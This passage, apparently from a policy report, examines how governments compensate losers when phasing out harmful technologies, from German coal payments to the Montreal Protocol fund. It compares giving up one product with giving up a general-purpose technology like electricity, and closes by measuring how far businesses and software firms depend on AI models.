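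Regulators can also restrict a whole chemical class, so that companies cannot avoid a ban by switching to a similar compound. Hart and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 5 million compounds contain the group of atoms that could form TFA, far too many to test individually. The European Union's 2024 ban on BPA in materials that touch food also covers other bisphenols that the Union has classified as hazardous. *EU* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, reports that companies quickly replaced banned groups of PFAS with similar ones, which is why the Union is working on a comprehensive ban.

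A broad rule covers some useful products that do little harm, or that nobody can yet replace. The PFAS family includes inhaler propellants and anaesthetics as well as refrigerants, and their makers and users can argue for exemptions. Five European countries proposed the comprehensive ban in early 2023, and officials were still working on it in June 2026. A regulator can reduce the delay by approving a flawed substitute for a fixed period, so companies know before they invest that they will have to switch again.

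## Paying companies, workers and countries that lose from a phase-out

Incumbents may block a phase-out even when a safe and affordable substitute exists, but a government can try to win them over with money. In the earlier example, a product does £10 of damage a year to each of 50 million people, and five manufacturers could replace it at a cost of £50 million a year each. If the government taxes each victim £6 a year and gives each manufacturer £60 million a year to replace it, each victim is £4 a year better off and each manufacturer gains £10 million a year.

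In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This phase-out passes their test even if the winners pay nothing. But a manufacturer that is about to lose £50 million a year will keep lobbying against the phase-out unless it is compensated.

### How payments can go wrong

Only the manufacturers know what the change would cost them, so they can overstate it. If each claims to need £90 million, the tax rises to £9 and the victims keep only £1 of the £10 they gain from the phase-out. If each claims £110 million, the tax would exceed the damage, and the government might abandon a worthwhile phase-out.

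Payments can also attract new claimants. If the government announces that it will pay £60 million a year for every factory it closes, a sixth company may open one that could never have made a profit.

The manufacturers also have to believe that the payments will continue. Once they have scrapped their equipment, they have little to bargain with, and a later government can stop paying. If they expect the money in only three years out of four, a promise of £60 million a year is worth £45 million a year to them, which is less than they would lose.

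Finally, the money may go to the wrong people. Suppose £30 million of each company's £50 million loss is wages its workers would no longer earn. Paying the company £60 million would make its shareholders richer but leave the workers with as much reason to oppose the phase-out as before.

### Germany's coal exit

In 2018 the German government appointed a commission of political, business and social groups, which proposed closing all coal power stations by 2038. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) records that the government chose to pay the owners because it thought closing stations without compensation would interfere more with property rights. The government also rejected a minimum carbon price, which had helped Britain phase out coal, because a price too low would delay closures and one too high might close many stations at once.

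From 2020, the German government held auctions in which owners of hard-coal power stations named the payment they would accept to close. It planned to close the remaining stations without compensation from 2027, so an owner who held out for a higher payment risked getting nothing. In the first auction, the grid regulator accepted bids covering 4.8 gigawatts at an average of about €66,000 per megawatt. The winning bids included one for the Moorburg station in Hamburg, which had opened only five years earlier.

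An auction needs competing bidders, and two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 per cent of Germany's lignite capacity. The government negotiated with them rather than holding an auction, and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. RWE's payment was about €300,000 per megawatt, more than four times the average in the first hard coal auction. Part of the difference is reasonable, because lignite stations are cheap to run and RWE also had to change its plans for the mines that supplied them.

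The coal regions will get far more than the companies. The government has set aside €41.09 billion for the regions until 2038, with up to €40 billion for the three main lignite regions, according to a press release from an economic research institute in Halle (IWH (2026)). The money is meant for infrastructure in a broad sense, according to the institute's interim evaluation (IWH (2025)). About 20,000 people worked directly in lignite, so the funds amount to some €2 million per job, but they are for whole regions and few of those workers will receive money directly. The evaluators found that spending was rising but expected results only in the long term, according to a summary (IWH (2025)).

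### Whether Germany overpaid

Clean Energy Wire reported a think tank's claim that RWE initially wanted at least 12 times what its lignite stations were worth. The government did not publish the formula behind the final compensation, but Greenpeace obtained it and commissioned Ember's *Germany’s flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021), which changed three of the government's assumptions.

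| Change to the formula | Total for RWE and LEAG |
|---|---|
| None | €4.4 billion |
| Use electricity and carbon prices from 2020, not 2017–2019 | €2.6 billion |
| Count some fixed costs as saved when a station closes | €2.1 billion |
| Compensate for three years of lost operation, not four to five | €2.8 billion |
| All three changes | €0.34 billion |

Greenpeace, which wanted a low figure, was not alone in doubting the payments. Oeko-Institut's *Assessment of the planned compensation payments* found that LEAG's sum was inappropriate under foreseeable conditions, and that RWE's was appropriate only if changing the mines proved expensive enough. *Germany Bids Farewell to Coal* (2022), from the Polish think tank OSW, reported that most experts blamed unrealistic assumptions for the size of the payments. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2021. It doubted, among other things,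 that the power stations would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, because 13 of RWE's 16 units dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine and electricity prices soared. Under a new calculation that Germany submitted in December 2022, eight of RWE's units would have earned €2.2 billion between their closure and the end of 2026. The compensation was worth €1.7 billion in comparable terms, because RWE would receive it in instalments up to 2029. RWE had also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money, while keeping two old ones open for 15 more months of high prices. The European Commission approved the payment in December 2023 and found that it was not too high, according to Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase out of coal*.

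The critics were probably right about the prices anyone could have expected in 2020. Germany had agreed to a fixed sum, and an unforeseen energy crisis then made it look cheap. The revised deal with LEAG avoids most of that risk. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the company is first compensated for its extra costs, including payments to workers whose income falls. A formula will then determine its lost profits when each station closes, and the total compensation cannot exceed €1.75 billion.

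The government was also paying to avoid lawsuits. Its earlier nuclear phase-out had ended with €2.4 billion in compensation after the constitutional court found part of it unlawful. Lexxion's *The European Commission’s Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* argues that the European Commission gave the nuclear case too little weight, though the article draws on a legal opinion given to LEAG. The coal companies agreed not to sue under an international investment treaty, and the government admitted that this had raised their compensation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Billions paid out to coal companies*. Other energy companies sued over the approval of RWE's payment, and the case was still pending in November 2025, according to *Lignite Phase Out In Germany* (Klotz, 2025).

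### Spain's agreement with its miners

Spain's coal industry was much smaller. In October 2018, after six weeks of talks, the Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 mines by the end of 2019 and to spend €250 million on the affected areas up to 2027. That is about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 jobs at risk. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and could retrain for green industries. The rest of the money was for local businesses, economic development and restoring the land.

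The government called a general election for April 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. The gap between the two groups had been steady in elections since 2008, but in this one the Socialists' vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. For comparison, an earlier study found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where companies had moved jobs abroad.

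The gain was no bigger in places with more miners, so payments to individuals were probably not the main cause. It was bigger in Asturias, where more miners belong to unions. Union leaders had explained the deal at local meetings, and Bolet and colleagues think the leaders' support won over other voters. The evidence for this is fairly weak because it compares one province with two others that may differ from it in many ways.

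The timing also helped the government, because European rules already required uncompetitive mines that had received state aid to close by the end of 2018. Some miners hoped for an extension, but many could see that if they rejected the agreement, the mines would close anyway and they would get no help. A government that wanted to close a profitable industry would have a harder time. The election also took place only three months after the agreement became law, so voters were judging promised help.

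### The fund that helped poorer countries give up CFCs

The Multilateral Fund, which brought developing countries into the Montreal Protocol, pays the "incremental cost" of switching, which is the extra cost minus any savings. For example, a refrigerator factory might need $600,000 of new equipment and spend $300,000 more on materials in its first year, but save $100,000 through a more efficient process. The fund would pay $800,000. It would not pay to make the factory bigger, and it covers higher running costs only for a limited time.

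Rich countries have contributed roughly $5 billion to the fund since 1991, and it has helped more than 140 developing countries. Its budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, the largest so far, partly because the fund now also pays for cutting HFCs. These sums are small next to Germany's coal payments because CFCs were much cheaper to replace than coal power.

The fund's rules address several of the problems in the example. A committee with equal numbers of rich and developing countries approves the spending, and it has limited the cost per kilogram of chemical avoided, which discourages inflated claims. The fund refused to pay for converting CFC equipment installed after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a factory to have it converted. It also doesn't pay for the share of a factory owned by a company from a rich country.

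A separate scheme under the Kyoto Protocol was much more generous. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that these credits would be worth €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from selling the refrigerant, so they had good reason to make as much refrigerant as the scheme allowed. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

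Even careful payments do not guarantee that a harm will stop. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC production. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. Without the network of instruments that measures these gases, the illegal production might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

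### What it would cost to pay China and India

In *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues counted every national scheme they could find that compensates people, companies and regions for losses from a coal phase-out. Of 43 countries that had promised to end coal power by a specific date, 23 had such a scheme, as did South Africa, which had set no date. The schemes were worth about $209 billion, of which five countries accounted for $191 billion.

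| Country | Planned compensation | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $66 billion | Its own budget |
| Indonesia | $55 billion | Rich countries |
| Vietnam | $43 billion | Rich countries |
| Poland | $15 billion | Its own revenues and the EU |
| South Korea | $12 billion | Its own budget |

The Indonesian and Vietnamese figures are much less certain than the German one. They come from Just Energy Transition Partnerships, under which donors had committed only $9 billion to Indonesia and $7 billion to Vietnam. Nacke and colleagues assumed that the support would continue until the last coal station closed. If we count only committed money, the world total falls to about $127 billion. Most of the partnership money also consists of loans, which the countries have to repay.

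Excluding the partnerships, about 65 per cent of the money goes to regional authorities for development and 23 per cent to coal companies. Only 6 per cent goes directly to workers, in four countries. Workers may get more than this if regional authorities choose to spend some of their share on retraining.

Countries with more ambitious plans generally pay more. Nacke and colleagues measured ambition by the carbon dioxide a country would avoid by closing stations before their usual retirement age, and found that compensation averaged $37.50 per tonne. They applied this rate to the closures that China and India would need in order to help limit warming to 2 °C:

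64 billion tonnes × $37.50 = $2.4 trillion

China would need $1.6 trillion of this and India $0.8 trillion. For 1.5 °C, the total would be $3.2 trillion. The annual payments would roughly equal all the world's official development aid, which was $176 billion in 2021.

These sums show how hard it would be for rich countries to buy a coal phase-out in Asia, but they are very rough. The study's range for 2 °C is $1.9 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and the average behind it includes German payments that many experts thought too high. The cost could fall if cheap solar power makes coal stations less profitable, since their owners would lose less by closing them.

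Nacke and colleagues conclude that compensation is essential for large, rapid phase-outs, because every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious plan offers it. This pattern is suggestive, but governments that care about the climate may also be more willing to spend on coal regions, whether or not they have to. They also point out that today's payments could encourage new coal stations if governments and companies expect to be paid for closing them later. A cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's would reduce that risk.

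### Whether people believe the promises

American workers have had reason to distrust this kind of promise since the 1960s. In 1962 unions supported freer trade partly because Congress had promised help for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The conditions were so strict that no worker received help until 1969. Union leaders called the programme "burial insurance", and by the early 1970s the main union federation was campaigning for limits on imports.

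The political scientists Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley found similar doubts when they interviewed and surveyed people in American fossil fuel communities for *Uncertain Futures* (2023). Many did not expect the government to deliver the jobs and investment it promised, or to keep supporting them after the next election. Bolet and colleagues cite other surveys in which people were less willing to accept a cost now when they doubted the later benefit would arrive.

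Governments sometimes break such promises. In March 2025, after a change of president, the United States withdrew from its partnerships with Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa. Germany's coal regions also cannot be sure that the closure dates will hold. The law required the government to review the phase-out by 15 August 2026, but the government missed the deadline because it first wanted to see whether companies would build enough gas power stations, according to Világgazdaság's *Beütött a valóság Németországban* (2026). A region that has planned for closure in 2030 may find that its coal power stations stay open or close before the new jobs exist.

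Companies can usually protect themselves better than workers can. RWE closed six units between 2020 and 2022 before it had received any compensation, but it had a signed contract and could afford lawyers. A miner who hears a minister promise new industries has no comparable protection. Spain came closer to solving this problem by writing specific payments into law and negotiating with unions that miners already trusted. Paying workers before they lose their jobs would protect them more, but the government would then have to trust them not to fight the closure.

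### Paying the people who caused the harm

Many people object that compensation rewards those who did the damage and charges those who suffered it. When Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, for example, it granted slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

One reply is that refusing to pay may hurt the victims more. In the example at the start of this section, every year of delay costs each victim the £4 they would have gained after paying the tax. University of Sussex's *To end King Coal’s reign, must his loyal subjects get paid* (2020) describes a paper that recommends paying coal companies billions of pounds for a similar reason. The reply only works if the owners could block the change. If a government could close their stations anyway, with little legal or political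 difficulty, the money would be better spent on the people harmed.

The objection is weaker for workers and their towns, because they did not decide to build the power stations and got only a small share of the profits. According to research that Bolet and colleagues cite, people are also less likely to see money as a bribe if it pays for things the whole community can use.

Compensating only owners who invested before the harm was well known would have been a poor way to remove opposition in Germany, because it would have excluded the power station units that RWE had the most to lose from closing. RWE would already have written off the cost of its 14 oldest units by their planned closing dates. The two units with large unrecovered costs, about €570 million in total in 2030, opened in 2012. Europe had begun charging power stations for their carbon dioxide seven years earlier, so RWE's moral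 claim to compensation was weakest for these two.

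## Giving up one product compared with giving up a general-purpose technology

Germany could pay RWE to close coal power stations because other stations could supply the same electricity. If the country gave up electricity itself, paying power companies could not make up for the loss, because almost everyone who uses electricity would lose too. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means that people use it across most of the economy and build further inventions on it.

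The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in 1995. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote their example of the electric motor, which saved factories some energy but also let engineers design better factories. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used the term "innovational complementarities" to describe how improvements in a general-purpose technology make research more productive in the industries that use it.

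Because of these links, losing the technology costs more than the combined cost of losing each use on its own. Suppose a country loses electricity only for its water pumps and has to deliver water by lorry, which costs £100 million a week. If it loses electricity only at filling stations, attendants pump fuel by hand and people drive less, which costs £50 million a week. If it loses both, the lorries run short of fuel and cannot deliver enough water, so the cost is far more than £150 million a week. Each use's fallback, the way of doing the task without the usual system, depended partly on the other use.

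Giving up electricity would also reduce the value of things that don't use it. The top floor of a tower block, for example, is worth little without a working lift.

### How factories came to depend on electricity

In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room.

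Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but at first most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in single-storey buildings, with lighter walls because no heavy shafts hung from the ceiling.

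American factories took decades to switch to electric motors, which provided about 5 per cent of their horsepower in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 55 per cent in 1919 and roughly 80 per cent in 1929, according to figures from Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing*. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, as companies built bigger power stations and connected them over wider areas. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also links the delay to slow progress in power transmission and finance. It found that factories that adopted electricity became more productive than those that did not. Average wages rose too, but workers' share of income fell.

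Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades. Electricity was only part of the reason. The end of mass immigration had made labour much more expensive, and David and Wright think companies responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer.

Factories might have gone back to steam faster than they left it, because they would not have needed to invent anything. But going back quickly would have meant finding boilers, shafts, mechanics and often new buildings, and scrapping electrical equipment long before it wore out. The economy had also outgrown its earlier power supply, since all the engines in American factories in 1899 had less than a quarter of the horsepower that factories used in 1929.

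Losing a supplier of electricity would have been much less serious than losing electricity itself. In 1929 factories still generated their own power for about 36 per cent of their motor capacity, so many could have kept some machines running if the utilities had failed.

### Four technologies compared

The table compares electricity with three harmful products from earlier sections. The cost shares are only roughly comparable because they measure spending in different ways.

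| | Main uses | Producers | Cost share | Drop-in substitute | Time taken to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Cooling, aerosols, foam, cleaning | Five companies dominated | Perhaps 1% of a refrigerator's cost | Nearly, for some uses | 8 years from the treaty to the American deadline |
| Lead additives | Raising petrol's octane | A few companies | About a penny a gallon in the 1920s | Yes for most cars, no for some aircraft | 22 years from the American unleaded rule to the ban; 47 worldwide |
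| Coal power | Generating electricity | A handful of companies in Britain | Under 1% of British national spending in 2012 | Yes, for people who use electricity | 12 years in Britain, from a 40% share to zero |
| Electricity | Nearly every home and workplace | Thousands of companies worldwide | Roughly 2% of national spending in rich countries | None | Not replaced; took about 45 years to reach 80% of American factory power |

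Electricity would be so much harder to give up because its users have nothing else to run their equipment on. The cost shares do not explain the difference, since none of them is large. The number of producers does not explain it either, since many of the companies that gave up coal still sell electricity.

When a general-purpose technology does harm, societies have usually kept the technology and changed a part of it or banned a particular use.

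### Making steam boilers safer

Steam engines drove American factories, trains and river boats for much of the nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate that steamboat explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. In 1824 a bill in Congress proposed an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but it soon failed. High-pressure boilers suited the western rivers, where fuel was plentiful and skilled labour was scarce.

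Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, three months after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but Mashaw (2008) explains in *Administration and "The Democracy"* why the inspections achieved little. The owner paid the inspector $5 and could look for a lenient one in any port along the route. The law did not define a safe boiler or set qualifications for inspectors. It also made fatal negligence a crime, but in ten years prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine.

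A second law, in 1852, was much more specific. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. Each engine needed two safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Builders had to use iron plates stamped with their quality, and engineers and pilots needed licences. The government paid inspectors a salary, so they no longer depended on fees from the owners they inspected.

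To estimate the laws' effect, Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. Between 1853 and 1860, the rate of explosions was on average about 63 per cent lower than they projected from the trend before 1852.

However, the rate had already fallen by 93 per cent between 1825 and 1851. Boatbuilders had improved their engines, and many had fitted separate pumps that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. These pumps had spread only shortly before the law, so they may have caused some of the fall after 1852. The gap between the actual and projected rates also narrowed, from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860. The law may have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway, although a projection becomes less reliable the further it runs.

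Steamboats remained dangerous. *Scientific American* counted 487 deaths on steamers in 1860, 308 of them from collisions. In 1865 boilers exploded on the *Sultana* near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

The steamboat laws did not protect people who worked near boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in 1881, reported that 170 American boilers had exploded the previous year and killed 259 people. Massachusetts introduced construction rules after a boiler killed 58 people at a shoe factory in 1905. ASME published a national code in 1914, over the objections of some boilermakers and railway managers and 90 years after the first bill in Congress.

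Railway locomotives had their own federal inspectors from 1912. According to *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007), inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, but at high cost, and progress stalled after 1932.

ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* shows that accidents with boilers and other pressurised vessels were killing about 13 people a year in North America by the 1990s. Deaths had fallen since 1880 partly because boilers became safer, but also because electric motors and petrol engines had replaced steam in most factories and vehicles.

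### Cleaner exhausts and a ban on steam trains

The regulation of car exhaust followed a similar course. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required American carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent by 1976. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters, which meant refiners had to supply unleaded petrol, but the government postponed the full limits until the early 1980s. It also weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides and restored the original figure only in the 1990s.

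The Environmental Protection Agency says new cars emit about 99 per cent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models. Although Americans now drive about three times as far as in 1970, total emissions of these pollutants would still be about 97 per cent lower than they were then if every car met the new standard.

Converters have not solved the problem of carbon dioxide. In one of the reactions inside a converter, carbon monoxide removes the oxygen from nitric oxide:

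2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

This removes two poisonous gases but produces carbon dioxide, as does burning the petrol. A carmaker can reduce carbon dioxide with a more efficient engine, but can eliminate it only by changing the fuel or replacing the engine. Correcting a part works best when the harm comes from something engineers can change without changing what the machine basically does.

In 1902, smoke and steam hid a signal in a railway tunnel under Manhattan, and the resulting collision killed 15 people. New York State then passed a ban on steam trains in Manhattan that took effect in July 1908. The railway had five years to replace them with electric trains, and it did so. The state needed a substitute for only this one use of steam, and steam trains ran elsewhere in the United States for another half-century.

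### Cuba after the loss of Soviet oil

Countries do not normally choose to give up a general-purpose technology, so the best evidence comes from countries that lost one involuntarily. Cuba came close in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union had supplied it with oil on generous terms, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba kept its engines and power stations but lost much of the fuel for them. Its oil imports fell from about 13 million tonnes in 1989 to about 6 million in 1992, and its economic output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993.

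Food became scarce because Cuba could no longer pay for the imports that had met about half its needs, and its farms were short of fuel. According to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a medical study, the food energy available to each person fell by 40 per cent. In surveys in two cities, average intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. Vitamin deficiencies caused anaemia in pregnant women and infants, and an epidemic of nerve damage that affected sight, mostly in men. Tuberculosis and deaths from infectious diseases also increased.

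Some health effects may have been good. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* links the food shortage to a rapid fall in deaths from diabetes and heart disease, but this happened between 1997 and 2002, after the worst of the shortage. The number of people with these diseases kept rising.

In the CES function described earlier, if energy is 4 per cent of costs, halving its supply would by itself reduce output by 29 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1 and by 43 per cent at 0.04. Cuba's output fell by about a third, which is between these figures, but this is weak support for the function because Cuba lost much more than oil, and nobody can say how much damage the loss of oil alone would have done. Cuba's foreign trade shrank by 80 per cent, which deprived it of machinery, medicines and buyers for its sugar. The United States also tightened its sanctions,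 and *Cuba's cardiovascular risk factors* mentions a debt crisis and major changes in government policy.

Cuba's experience may also make the loss of a technology look easier to reverse than it would be. The economy did not fully recover until after 2000, when Venezuela began to supply oil on favourable terms. Cubans could use that oil in the engines they already had, whereas a country that had scrapped its engines would have needed much longer to recover.

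In January 2026 Cuba again lost most of its imported oil, after the United States stopped shipments from Venezuela and threatened other countries that supplied Cuba. Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels a day (El Nacional, *Cuba se desangra sin combustible por EE.UU*) and produces about 40,000 (Gulf News, *Starved of fuel, Cubans scramble to make ends meet*). Some Cubans adapted by cycling to work, cooking on charcoal or buying solar panels. But food and other goods piled up at the port of Mariel because lorries had no diesel, and a grid collapse in July left 9.6 million people without power (South China Morning Post, *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year*, 2026).

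Even solar power, the substitute, depended partly on the missing fuel. Cuba had installed 1,300 megawatts of it in two years, but its energy minister said that fuel shortages had made the grid too unstable to use it well, according to Infostart's *Kuba az amerikai olajblokád fő károsultja, teljesen kifogyott dízelből és fűtőolajból* (2026).

The blockade's effects on health are again hard to separate from those of other causes. *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports a claim by Cuban state media that the survival rate for children with cancer had fallen from 85 to 65 per cent since January, though the government has an interest in blaming the blockade. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that infant mortality had also risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births over the previous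 decade. El Nacional cites a forecast that output will fall by more than 7 per cent in 2026, after falling by more than 15 per cent between 2020 and 2025.

### When each description fits

Counting uses is a poor way to tell a single product from a general-purpose technology. CFCs had several uses, but these hardly depended on each other. Electronics companies could change how they cleaned circuit boards without waiting for a new refrigerant. If every use of a product can change separately, the total cost of giving it up is close to the sum of the costs of changing each use.

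Coal power was easier to give up because it was only one way of generating electricity, the general-purpose technology, which stayed. A kettle works the same whether its electricity comes from coal or wind. Coal was much closer to a general-purpose technology in 1900, when steam engines drove about 80 per cent of American factory machinery and coal also heated homes and powered trains. Electricity and oil eventually replaced coal and steam in nearly all those uses. So a society can give up a general-purpose technology, but in this case better ones were available and the change still took half a century or more.

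Economists have also applied the term "general-purpose technology" so widely that it risks losing its meaning. David and Wright point to lists that include lasers, railways and the factory system, and suggest that some of these belong under broader inventions. A government deciding whether to withdraw something can avoid much of this argument by asking what else would stop working. "One product" is the right description if people could keep the service and most of their equipment, even if the product has many uses, while "general-purpose" is better if other inventions and the usual fallbacks would fail too.

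The cost of a withdrawal depends on what the government wants to withdraw. Withdrawing an AI model, for example, means giving up only one product if its users can easily move to another company's model. If a fault affected every available model, users would have to do without AI, and the cost would depend on how much they had built around it.

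## How far people and organisations depend on AI, and what happens when it is withdrawn

A company that uses an AI model every day may depend on its supplier, on the abilities of the most capable models, or on having some kind of AI. In each case, its dependence is how much it would lose if it had to switch to the best remaining alternative.

Suppose an insurer's staff process 1,000 claims a day with one of the best AI models. They could process 970 with a rival developer's model of similar ability, 800 with an older model and 300 with no AI.

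| What the insurer loses | Best fallback | Claims a day | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its supplier | A rival's leading model | 970 | 3% |
| All of the most capable models | An older model | 800 | 20% |
| AI as such | Staff working alone | 300 | 70% |

The insurer depends heavily on AI but hardly at all on its supplier, because a rival sells something nearly as good. The insurer's loss cannot get smaller from one row to the next, because each withdrawal removes options without adding any.

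These figures assume the fallback is ready. If the insurer had dismissed the people who knew how to assess a claim, it might process almost no claims without AI. The first row also assumes the rival can take on more work. The rival could easily serve one more insurer, but if a large supplier shut down, the others might not have enough computers for all of that supplier's customers.

Wide use of AI does not prove dependence on it. If everyone at a company uses AI only to tidy up emails, without it they would each spend a few more minutes a day on them. A smaller company whose product runs on an AI model might have to close if it lost access.

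### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 25.0 per cent at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives a figure of 22 per cent for the end of July 2026.

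Changes in the wording make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI used in any business function. Among companies with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's data that the share had risen to about 41 per cent by October.

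That month the bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence", after a presidential order renamed the technology. The share of businesses that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent between consecutive surveys (IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*).

Other surveys give very different figures, largely because they ask different people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of Americans used generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18 per cent of businesses said they used AI. Some employees use AI even though their employer has not adopted it. The figure for businesses, which comes from the Census, also counts a corner shop and a bank equally, and weighting businesses by their number of employees raises it to 32 per cent. IT-Online's *AI adoption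 accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, as did 52 per cent of those with at least 250.

Most businesses that use AI do not seem to use it for much. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a longer Census survey from the winter of 2025–2026, to which about 10 per cent of businesses responded. Of those that used AI, 57 per cent used it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66 per cent used it only to assist with tasks that people still did. Only 2 per cent had cut jobs because of it.

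Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Of their companies, 69 per cent used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. If they are right, most of these companies would have lost little by giving it up.

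Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had been through its training programme and found that 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Some users say they depend on AI. In a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, 78 per cent of small businesses that used AI said limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would reduce their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber lobbies for businesses, and the owners were predicting the effects of a restriction they had not experienced.

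### Software companies

Programmers rely on AI much more than most workers. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic is an extreme case. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions (short blocks of code) that Americans published on the code-sharing site GitHub.

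Without Claude, Anthropic's engineers would write some of the code themselves, so the company would not necessarily produce 80 per cent less of it. A better guide is the company's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared their output using its best model, Mythos Preview, with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. If that were right, losing AI would cut output on the same projects by three-quarters. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. If AI only doubled output, losing it would cut output by half.

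The poll measures dependence on AI in general, since the alternative was no AI at all. Anthropic's records also give some indication of how much its engineers depend on the most capable models. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended programming tasks, compared with about 26 per cent six months earlier. If the engineers had gone back to six-month-old models, the failure rate on these tasks could therefore have risen from about a quarter to about three-quarters. The comparison is rough because another copy of Claude judged the results, and engineers may have changed what they asked for as the models improved.

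One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Even an engineer who can still program may struggle to take over software that nobody on the team has written or read closely.

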